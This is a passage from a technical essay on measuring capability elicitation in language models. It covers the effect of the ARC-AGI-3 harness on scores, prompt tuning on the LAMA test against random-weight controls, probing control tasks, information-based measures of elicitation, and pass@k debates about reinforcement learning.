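| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
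|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. In runs where both harnesses solved a game, the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens.

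OpenAI had complained about the original harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the harness discarded all the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after each action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

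OpenAI has an interest in this argument, since the two settings belong to its own service, but ARC Prize later measured an even larger effect itself. OpenAI's models learn in training to use their earlier reasoning, so discarding that reasoning probably handicaps them more than it would a model trained to rely on written notes. The Standard harness is the same for every model, but it may still suit some better than others, as a five-shot prompt can.

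ARC Prize's reason for a common interface resembles the argument for a shared prompt. The Decoder reports that the organisation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular task. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-written harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The memory features in the Provider Adapter differ from such a harness because they contain nothing about the puzzles and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products.

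ARC Prize therefore uses the two scores for different purposes. The Standard harness is for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model works with its developer's own tools for managing memory. ARC Prize's testing policy requires every ARC-AGI-3 result to be clearly labeled with the harness that produced it.

People still quickly mixed up scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which the outlet had also published without a warning. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra's lead was 55 points instead of 92. That is still a very large lead, but over a third of the apparent gap came from the change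 in harness.

Neither harness gives every model the same budget. ARC Prize has a general limit of $10,000 per run, yet all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than $17,000. Comparing models at equal cost would require reporting how each model's score changes with spending.

A later result used software fitted more closely to the model. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building agents, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The higher figure is Strands' own. ARC Prize tests leading models on games it keeps private, so a score on the public games would not be directly comparable. If the result holds up on unseen games, Astra's official lead of more than 30 points over Opus 5 would disappear once each model had software that suited it, and the benchmark would be too easy to show which model was better.

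## Whether a tuned prompt reveals a capability or supplies it

A prompt fitted to one model can raise its score by tens of points, but some of the gain may come from knowledge that the prompt brought in. In an extreme case, someone might use an enormous amount of computation to find a prompt that makes GPT-3 write a correct proof that P ≠ NP, the computer science conjecture that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. The proof would be astonishing from a model that usually got five-digit additions wrong, except that in this case the prompt either contains the proof or was harder to find than the proof would have been.

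The objection that the password contains the proof is separate from the objection that the password was very hard to find. If the password contains the proof, GPT-3 only had to copy it, but if it contains no trace of the proof, GPT-3 did write the proof, however long the search took. A long search makes the model less useful, and it would be unfair to compare GPT-3 with a model whose prompt got five minutes of work, but GPT-3 may still have had the capability.

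However, a search for prompts can produce a high score that doesn't reflect the model's capability, even if the prompt contains none of the answers. Suppose a model is only guessing on twenty yes-or-no questions, and its guesses change at random with the wording of the prompt. Each prompt then has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of getting all twenty right. A program that tries a million prompts and checks each against the answer key has a better than even chance of finding one that does. That prompt might have nothing to do with the questions, and with it the model would get only about ten right on twenty new ones.

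When a new prompt suddenly works, it usually seems to have made the task clearer to GPT-3 rather than given it a clever hint. The Python-style prompt that raised GPT-3's sorting accuracy to 76%, for example, gave no extra information about how to sort. But people can give hints without noticing. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to tiny movements by his questioners, and his owner didn't realize he was helping the horse.

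### The person behind the prompt

nost's objection that a tuned prompt tests a person and a machine together applies to some extent even to an untuned one, because picking a sensible prompt takes some knowledge of language. nost didn't doubt that language models could be smart without people. The worry was that, with a person involved, nobody can see which parts of the work a machine could easily do alone.

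A game-playing agent that uses a language model to read text, for example, would have no person to write its prompts. The rest of the agent has no knowledge of language, so it might be very bad at finding good ones. But it might not need to find any, because the right information might already be present in the model's internal activity even when the prompt is bad and the information doesn't reach the output. nost later added that research on soft prompts had partly clarified this.

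Janus accepted nost's objection but expected people to automate the person's part, for example by filtering outputs, fine-tuning the model or building it into a larger system. GEPA has since shown that writing prompts often doesn't require a person either.

Even when a program tunes the prompt, we still don't know where the knowledge in the prompt comes from. A program that scores prompts on a thousand labelled examples uses a thousand answers, and information from those answers may end up in the prompt.

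### Training prompts on a model that knows nothing

Researchers can find out how much a prompt learns from its training examples by training it on a model that has no knowledge. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) did this with the LAMA test of factual recall and BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights that fills in missing words.

Earlier researchers treated a LAMA score as a lower bound on the number of facts a model stores, and searched for better prompts to raise it. They kept the test facts out of the data used to find those prompts. This seemed sufficient, because learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help predict where John Donne was born.

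Zhong and colleagues trained a soft prompt for each of the 41 relations in LAMA, using 800 facts for training and 200 for development. BERT's accuracy rose from 31.1% with hand-written prompts to 48.6%. But the training facts were also quite useful for predicting the test answers without a language model. Always giving the most common training answer for a relation scored 17.3%. About 72% of the questions about continents, for instance, had the answer Antarctica. A simple classifier that also used the words in each name scored 24.6%. For example, an organisation with "football" in its name is likely to be a member of FIFA.

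The team then trained soft prompts in the same way on models with random weights. These models had the same architecture but had learned nothing, so any success beyond luck had to come from training the prompt. The table gives accuracy on a slightly smaller set of facts:

| Model | Hand-written prompt | Soft prompt | Soft prompt, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.6% | 50.8% | 19.9% |
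| BERT-large | 32.2% | 52.7% | 19.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23.6% | 47.8% | 19.6% |
| ALBERT | 27.4% | 44.6% | 16.9% |

On a model with random weights, the soft prompts worked mostly by making it give the same common answer every time. A BERT with random weights got 72.3% of the continent questions right, and every correct answer was Antarctica.

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives only a rough estimate, 30.9%, of the share of facts that BERT-base learned in pretraining. The estimate could be too low, because BERT may also have learned some of the facts that the random model got right. It could also be too high, because a prompt may exploit patterns in its training data more easily when the model has been pretrained. AutoPrompt, which searches for a text prompt instead of training vectors, scored 0% on the random BERT, but on the pretrained BERT it found prompts for six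 relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time.

One of those relations was the position a person held. AutoPrompt excluded proper nouns and correct answers from its prompts to prevent cheating. Its prompt for this relation contained the words "explorers voting municipal", an arrow and "consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" to every question. About 27% of the people in the test were bishops, so the prompt scored 27.2%, compared with 8.0% for the hand-written prompt.

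Even adding one word can have this effect. When another search method changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a", BERT answered "bishop" for 50.9% of the people instead of 9.5%.

Zhong and colleagues also divided the original test into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if the simple classifier got it right, or if a BERT model with random initial weights or random initial word vectors got it right after fine-tuning on the training facts. The rest were hard.

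| Prompt | All facts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Mined or paraphrased | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Soft prompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, easy facts account for more than four fifths of AutoPrompt's improvement over hand-written prompts and nearly two thirds of the soft prompts' improvement. But soft prompts also added almost nine points on the hard facts, so they probably brought out some knowledge that the other prompts missed. For example, BERT's prediction for where the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked was London with the hand-written prompt, Copenhagen with AutoPrompt's and Oslo, the right answer, with the soft prompt.

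The division isn't perfect. Some hard facts may follow patterns that the three models missed, and BERT may know many of the easy ones. For example, it takes little training to guess that the capital of Sarajevo Canton is Sarajevo. Zhong and colleagues also say they can't tell, for any single answer, whether BERT recalled it or the prompt had learned to produce it. Two years later, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still called it unclear whether tuned prompts bring new knowledge into a model, though it noted that some may work better only because their wording is closer to the model's training text.

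### Control tasks

The same problem had already come up in research on language models' internal vectors. To find out whether a model represents grammar, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's vector for each word and predicts, for example, whether the word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy may mean that the vectors contain this information, or that the probe has learned grammar from its own training examples.

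Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing each probe on a second task with meaningless answers. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. If "soup" got tag 17, it was tag 17 in every sentence. A model's knowledge of grammar can't help with this, so the probe has to memorise the tags. They defined

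selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26 points for the first probe and only 4.5 for the second, so the second probe's extra 0.1 points of accuracy are little evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its extra layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

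An evaluator could test prompt tuning in a similar way by giving each restaurant a random label, tuning a prompt on some of each restaurant's reviews, and checking whether the prompt predicts the labels for the rest. If it does, the tuning method can store arbitrary facts, and a high score on the real labels would not be enough to show that the model already had the capability.

This control can also mislead. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make an unnatural task, best solved by pure memorisation. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in ordinary English, but the control task gives it the same tag every time.

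*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a more serious difficulty when it used trained prefixes in place of a probe. The prefixes scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below their score on the real ones, so they looked like very unselective probes. But on a GPT-2 with random weights, they barely did better than always giving the most common tag. The prefixes must have relied on the trained GPT-2 to memorise the random tags, perhaps because it makes words easy to tell apart. So a prompt that learns a meaningless task may still be relying on the model's abilities.

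Researchers still use control tasks, often designed around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning would help it recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

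### What a prompt can make a fixed model do

Mathematical results on prompting seem to conflict. Some show that a prompt has only limited influence on a model, and others show that the right prompt can make a model compute almost anything.

The limits come from attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words. (Nearly all current language models are transformers.) For each word, an attention layer takes a weighted average of vectors from the words it can see. Let o be this average without a prompt. If a prompt receives a share α of the weight, the result is

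o′ = (1 − α) · o + α · b

where b is an average of the prompt's own vectors. Suppose the layer gives "soup" twice as much weight as "cold" when it processes a review. A prompt can reduce both weights and add something of its own, but "soup" still gets twice as much weight as "cold". Petrov and colleagues used this kind of argument in 2023 to show that trained prefixes can only bias the output of an attention layer, as *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) explains.

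A prefix adds trained vectors at every layer of the model, whereas a soft prompt adds them only at the input. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks prefixes as more powerful than soft prompts, and soft prompts as more powerful than text. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, in a model that reads from left to right, every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix if both methods count positions the same way. The prompt comes before the question, so its internal vectors are the same for every question, and a prefix can reproduce them. A text prompt is a soft prompt made of ordinary word vectors, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to text prompts.

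But the limit applies only to a single layer. Once a prompt has changed one layer's output, the next layer receives different vectors and may weight "soup" and "cold" quite differently. In experiments, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* found that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more. The limit therefore doesn't prove that prompts can only reveal abilities the model already had.

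*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of limit on what a prompt can do. A network trained on many tasks learns to behave as if it were inferring which task it faces, with the prompt as evidence. For example, a network might be trained on only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. A prompt full of heads can bring its predicted probability of heads close to 70%. But if it always predicts this way, no sequence of tosses can raise that probability above 70%, and making it predict a two-headed coin requires changing its weights. Real language models are trained on vastly more varied data, so it is much harder to say what their training doesn't cover.

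The results that seem to conflict with these limits are about specially designed transformers. According to *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), several teams have designed transformers that can approximate any function in a broad class if they get the right prompt, a property called universality. Another team designed one that is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer program can if it gets a suitable prompt. Other proofs show that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset.

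The Turing-completeness proof uses weights chosen to make the transformer, in effect, run its prompt as a program. Training on web text sets weights for a different purpose, and the theorem doesn't show that a model like GPT-3 contains anything similar. Even if it did, we would learn little about what the model knows, because the prompt could supply the answer, just as a program containing a proof that P ≠ NP could make a laptop print the proof.

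Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can accurately give every possible set of answers using text prompts that are not too long compared with the answers. Very short prompts fail simply because there are fewer of them than there are long answers. Very long prompts can outweigh the question, so that the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. But the length at which this happens depends on the model, so the theorem doesn't mean that a page of instructions is too long.

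Yu and colleagues' result on searching for prompts resembles the second complaint about the password. For any puzzle in 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle that nobody knows a quick general method for solving, they can construct a transformer and a task for which a good prompt exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who can tell whether a good prompt exists can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution. This makes finding the best text prompt extremely difficult in the worst case, but ordinary tasks can be much easier, and GEPA often found useful prompts within a few thousand runs.

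### Checks for supplied answers

Testing on new questions is the best protection against a search that overfits a prompt to its examples. Yu and colleagues calculate how many examples a search needs to guarantee that its winning prompt will score about as well on new questions as it did on those examples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 20-token prompt, their formula requires more than 180,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a difference of at most ten points. This worst-case guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length. If the evaluator fixes the prompt first and then tests it on questions not used in the search, about 185 questions are enough for the same margin and confidence.

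The new questions shouldn't share the accidental patterns of the questions used to tune the prompt. LAMA's test facts weren't used to tune the prompts, but a prompt that always produced "Antarctica" still did well on them. An evaluator can reduce this problem by balancing the answers or taking questions from another source, and by reporting the score of a simple classifier trained on the same examples as the prompt.

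Another check is to test one prompt on many variants of the task. nost accepted that if a single prompt works on every variant, the model surely has the capability. A sorting prompt, for instance, should also work on longer lists, negative numbers and words. The P ≠ NP password would fail if someone asked for a proof of a different theorem.

Giving the same prompt to a weaker model can show how much help the prompt contains. Suppose a weaker model that normally solves 5% of a set of difficult problems solves 80% with the tuned prompt. The prompt might contain the solutions, or it might only explain a confusing answer format, so the evaluator still has to read it. If the weaker model doesn't improve, that is some evidence that the prompt doesn't supply the capability, but the model may just be unable to follow the prompt. An untrained model can't be used to test a text prompt because it can't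 read. It can serve as a control for a soft prompt, but only if the evaluator trains a new soft prompt on it, because vectors trained for one model generally don't work in another.

The evaluator should also search the prompt for the test answers, including paraphrases and worked solutions to nearly identical problems. A search for the answer itself would not flag AutoPrompt's "bishop" prompt, so it also helps to run the prompt with the question left blank or with an unrelated name in its place. If the model still answers "bishop", the answer comes from the prompt.

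## How to measure the difficulty of elicitation

Instead of asking whether a model can do a task, an evaluator can ask how well it does for each amount of elicitation. The answer is a curve:

S(e) = the best score anyone has reached with effort e or less

The curve never falls, because a larger budget still allows everything that a smaller one did. If it starts low and jumps after a little effort, the model probably had the capability already. If it rises slowly over a lot of training, the training probably taught the model something.

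The effort needed to elicit a capability can be measured in information, labelled examples, attempts or computation, and the results can differ greatly depending on the measure. A password that makes GPT-3 prove P ≠ NP might be short, and so contain little information, but still take an enormous amount of computation to find.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure the effort of elicitation. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly draws them out. Its supporters had pointed to models that needed only a few training examples, a few changed weights or a good prompt. To compare these kinds of evidence, Vergara-Browne and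 colleagues treated each as a computer program and measured its length in bits.

In their framework, a task T consists of a set of possible questions, the probability of each question and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the questions. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is

C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

For school mathematics problems and a target of 90%, this program is presumably very long, since it has to understand English, plan a solution and do the sums. It could be much shorter if it could use a language model:

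C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to the model θ

Such a program might only have to load the model and put a few solved problems before each question. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model holds about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

This can't be negative, because a program with access to a model can ignore it. It also can't exceed the compressed size of the model by more than a small constant, because a program without access could contain a compressed copy of the model.

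Suppose that a compressed proof of P ≠ NP takes a million bits. A program that prints the proof is then about a million bits long. If GPT-3 needs a password that contains the whole proof, a program that uses GPT-3 has to include that password, so it is also about a million bits long. Because the two programs are nearly the same length, GPT-3 gets almost no credit. It gets a little because its knowledge of English and mathematics helps to compress the text. If a 500-bit password that contained nothing of the proof were enough, GPT-3 would get credit for nearly the whole million bits.

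### Estimating the length with real programs

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. If a 5,000-bit program scores 70% using a model, then C(T_70% | θ) is at most 5,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs for each task and kept those that no other program matched on both length and score.

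They wrote the programs in Python, and counted the script and any data it loads but not the standard software libraries. There were three kinds:

- Some programs contain a prompt with solved examples, sometimes along with an explanation of the task. The model itself compresses the prompt, so examples that it finds predictable cost very little.
- Others contain compressed training examples. When the program runs, it unpacks the examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
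- The rest contain changes to the weights, usually in the form of small trained matrices that the program adds to the model.

The length covers only the finished program. If researchers try a thousand prompts and keep one, they count the bits in that prompt but not the other 999 prompts, the labelled examples they used to choose it, or the computation.

### Curves for SmolLM3 and Olmo3

The team tested three open models: SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. The tasks were the mathematics problems of GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval's instructions. Without any adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. The table gives some points on the curves for base models:

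| Model | Task | Score | Length of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo3-7B | Mathematics | 67.6% | about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) |
| SmolLM3 | Mathematics | 58.4% | about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
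| Olmo3-7B | Instructions | 68.5% | about 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) |

Most of the 4,358 bits in the first row may be overhead, because the Python script takes up 3,704 bits in every program that uses a few-shot prompt. If this was one of those programs, its compressed examples took only about 650 bits, or some 80 bytes. That is too little to teach a model school mathematics, so the examples must mainly have shown Olmo3-32B what to do and how to write its answer.

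Few-shot prompts are at the short end of the curves, where they use very few bits and usually bring modest gains. Programs that fine-tune the model on a small set of examples do better in the middle, and the longest programs contain weight changes. A few-shot score may therefore be far below what longer programs can achieve.

The team often needed programs megabytes long to reach the highest scores it got from base models, and one of 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 on mathematics. That last figure is probably far too high. Three billion 16-bit weights take up about that much space, so the program presumably contains a complete set of retrained weights and doesn't need the original model. A shorter program could instead contain the training data, which compresses to about 30 million bits, and repeat the training. This should in principle give the same result with less than a thousandth of the length.

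The same point applies to earlier work in which researchers compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per weight and concluded that fine-tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, that would still be three billion bits, a hundred times as many as in the training data that produced the changes.

Post-training made the programs much shorter. For post-trained models, scores hardly improved beyond a program length of about 10,000 bits, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that less than a kilobyte is enough for strong performance. Post-training also raised the scores, with SmolLM3's best result rising from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instructions.

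Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training surfacing what the model had already learned. Pretraining mattered, since they got at most 1.1% on mathematics from Olmo3-7B with random weights. But short programs for a post-trained model don't show whether post-training elicited the ability or taught it, because anything it taught is now in the weights and doesn't count towards the program's length. The developers of SmolLM3 used about 150 gigabytes of text for post-training, and both models' training data included material made for GSM8K and IFEval.

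### How much information a prompt can carry

Counting bits can also give an upper bound on how much of an answer a prompt could have supplied. When an evaluator chooses one of 12 prompts from a fixed list, the choice adds at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. This bound holds only if the list already exists. If one of the prompts contained a proof that P ≠ NP, the list would contain a million bits, even though choosing that prompt would still take only 3.6.

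Choosing among 12 prompts can add about 3.6 bits of information, which can hardly help a model that is guessing on a long test if none of the prompts contains answers. Searching through a million prompts can add about 20 bits, enough to find one that gets twenty yes-or-no questions right by luck.

However, a single bit can make a large difference if the model can already distinguish the classes. Suppose a model separates two kinds of reviews perfectly but always swaps their labels, so it scores 0%. One bit is enough to specify that the labels should be swapped back, which would raise the score to 100%.

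Longer prompts leave more room for answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most 15.6 bits, so a page of 500 tokens carries at most 7,800. Ordinary English is much more predictable, and the real figure would be far lower. A soft prompt of 20 vectors, with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits in each, can hold

20 × 4,096 × 16 = 1,310,720 bits

That is enough to store the answers to about 655,000 four-option questions. Training is unlikely to use all of this space, but the limit is too high to rule out that a soft prompt has stored the answers from its training data.

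*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports much tighter limits from fine-tuning. The researchers trained only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If each weight has 16 bits, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, about 1/800 of what the soft prompt can hold. The share of the gap closed followed a logistic curve as the number of trained weights grew, and this pattern held across tasks, model families and model sizes, including reasoning models.

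The training could hardly have stored solutions to many problems in so little space. The fully fine-tuned model is only a reference point, though, and format may explain part of the gap.

### Eliciting a capability or teaching it

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model learns from a file during fine-tuning. The file's size shows only how much information it could hold.

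The calculation resembles the minimum description length method for choosing prompts, but the model trains on each example instead of reading it in the prompt. It predicts each label before training on it, and the total cost of storing the labels, in bits, is

MDL = − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁)

where θᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples. Some of this cost would remain even with the final model, which still can't predict every label perfectly. If the final model needs L bits per label on new examples, and there are n training examples, the excess description length is

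EDL = MDL − n · L

It measures how much the model has learned from the training labels that also helps with new questions.

In an invented example, two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, so encoding each label takes one bit, and training reduces this to 0.1 bits for both. The first model gets there after a single example. Encoding 100 labels during its training takes 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 bits, compared with 10 bits using the final model, so the excess is 0.9 bits. The second model improves steadily over 10,000 examples, averaging 0.55 bits per label, so its excess is 10,000 × (0.55 − 0.1) = 4,500 bits. The two models perform equally well before and after training, but the second had to learn 5,000 times as much.

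Donoway and colleagues would call the first case eliciting and the second teaching. When training elicits a capability, the total excess is small compared with the improvement, and the excess per example falls as the dataset grows because later examples add almost nothing. If training teaches the capability instead, the excess per example may rise for a while, for instance because the model has to learn several separate things before any of them is much use.

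In one of their toy models, a single example can be enough because the learner already knows the possible rules and only has to find out which one applies. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules for labelling reviews, and seven of them would label a particular review positive. If the label is negative, only one rule is left. That label had a probability of 1/8, so it supplied three bits, the amount needed to pick one rule out of eight. A pretrained model may be in a similar position. It could plausibly continue "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or with "A simple addition problem", and one example would show which is wanted.

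But such an informative example is unusual. If an evaluator used this review without knowing the right rule, its label would supply only about 0.54 bits on average, because the label would usually be positive and rule out just one possibility. The mutual information between a label and the rule is an average of this kind, and it can't exceed the entropy of either, so Donoway and colleagues are mistaken to suggest that it can be much larger than the label's entropy. An example can reveal the whole rule, but choosing that example may require already knowing the rule.

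If the labels are random, the excess should be close to zero, because nothing in them helps to predict new ones. Memorising the training set therefore doesn't count as learning. Donoway and colleagues report that this held in their experiments on models with up to 14 billion weights. In another experiment, they taught models a skill such as multiplication before measuring how much the models learned from a related task. Training on the related task then looked like eliciting an ability instead of teaching one, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

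*Bits That Count* finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it, for a comparable score. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to produce a large part of a model's best performance. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

Excess description length depends on the training method, because a poorly chosen learning rate can make a model learn slowly from examples it could have used well. A low value can also mean that training failed, so it is a sign of elicitation only if the score went up. The first few examples may mainly teach the model the answer format. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself.

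### Counting attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this is 63%. For a whole test, evaluators average it over the problems. They usually don't know p, so they sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

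where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 3 of 100 answers are correct, the estimate for k = 10 is 27%.

Plotting pass@k against k gives another curve of score against effort, but random guessing also produces a rising curve. On a four-option question, guessing passes about 76% of the time at k = 5 and 94% at k = 10. This is because the scorer picks out the correct answer from the attempts. With ten attempts, that can supply up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, and the answer to a four-option question contains only two. A computer program that passes a set of demanding tests may contain hundreds of bits. Guessing is unlikely to produce one in a thousand attempts, because picking out the correct attempt can supply only about ten bits.

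In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to examine what reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers adds to a model. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Base models also overtook trained ones on programming tasks and on questions with images.

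Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, and can stop it from finding others. In one of their runs, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

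The base models were given no solved examples, so that their prompts would match those of the trained models, and they often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. A few-shot prompt might have raised the base models' scores with one attempt, so a better prompt could have produced some of the apparent gain from training.

Lucky guesses can inflate scores when a model gets many attempts at each problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The base model solved all of them with 8,192 attempts per problem. Guessing could explain this result, since a program that picked uniformly at random among 30 values would solve about 97% of the problems with 100 attempts at each.

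Dragoi and colleagues prefer to measure the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, which they call Cover@τ. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, their starting model solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. After a common form of reinforcement learning, these figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. They also show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ across values of τ, with more weight on low success rates as k grows. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight is on success rates below 1%.

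Researchers differ on how large k, the number of attempts per problem, should be. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32, because more attempts make it more likely that flawed reasoning will reach the right answer by chance. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that, once k is large enough, further attempts rarely solve new problems, so the problems that remain unsolved could mark a practical limit of the model.

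Guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. At least one answer had valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

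Others argued that the training had been too short. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a team led by Liu claimed in 2025 that longer reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested whether the pass@k curves really cross. Separate error bars at each k can't establish a crossing, because estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers. Yang therefore required clear evidence that the trained model was ahead at some smaller k and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with common limits on answer length, only one met this standard. It did so narrowly, and no longer met it after a correction for the number of models tested.

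The limit on answer length strongly affected the results. Base models tend to write longer answers, and answers cut off by the limit count as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model had 31% of its answers cut off, compared with 12% for its trained version, and the two models' curves didn't cross. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens the curves crossed, but the crossing was statistically clear only with a limit of 32,000.

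On 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. The effect therefore occurs in some models, but is less general than the 2025 results suggested.

Yang also found that reinforcement learning affects equally difficult problems very differently. One base model solved each of two problems from a mathematics competition in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On average, training helped with hard problems, and the drop in performance at large k (many attempts per problem) came from the 2 to 3% of problems on which the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer. If training lowers the success rate on a problem from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of solving it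 within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%.

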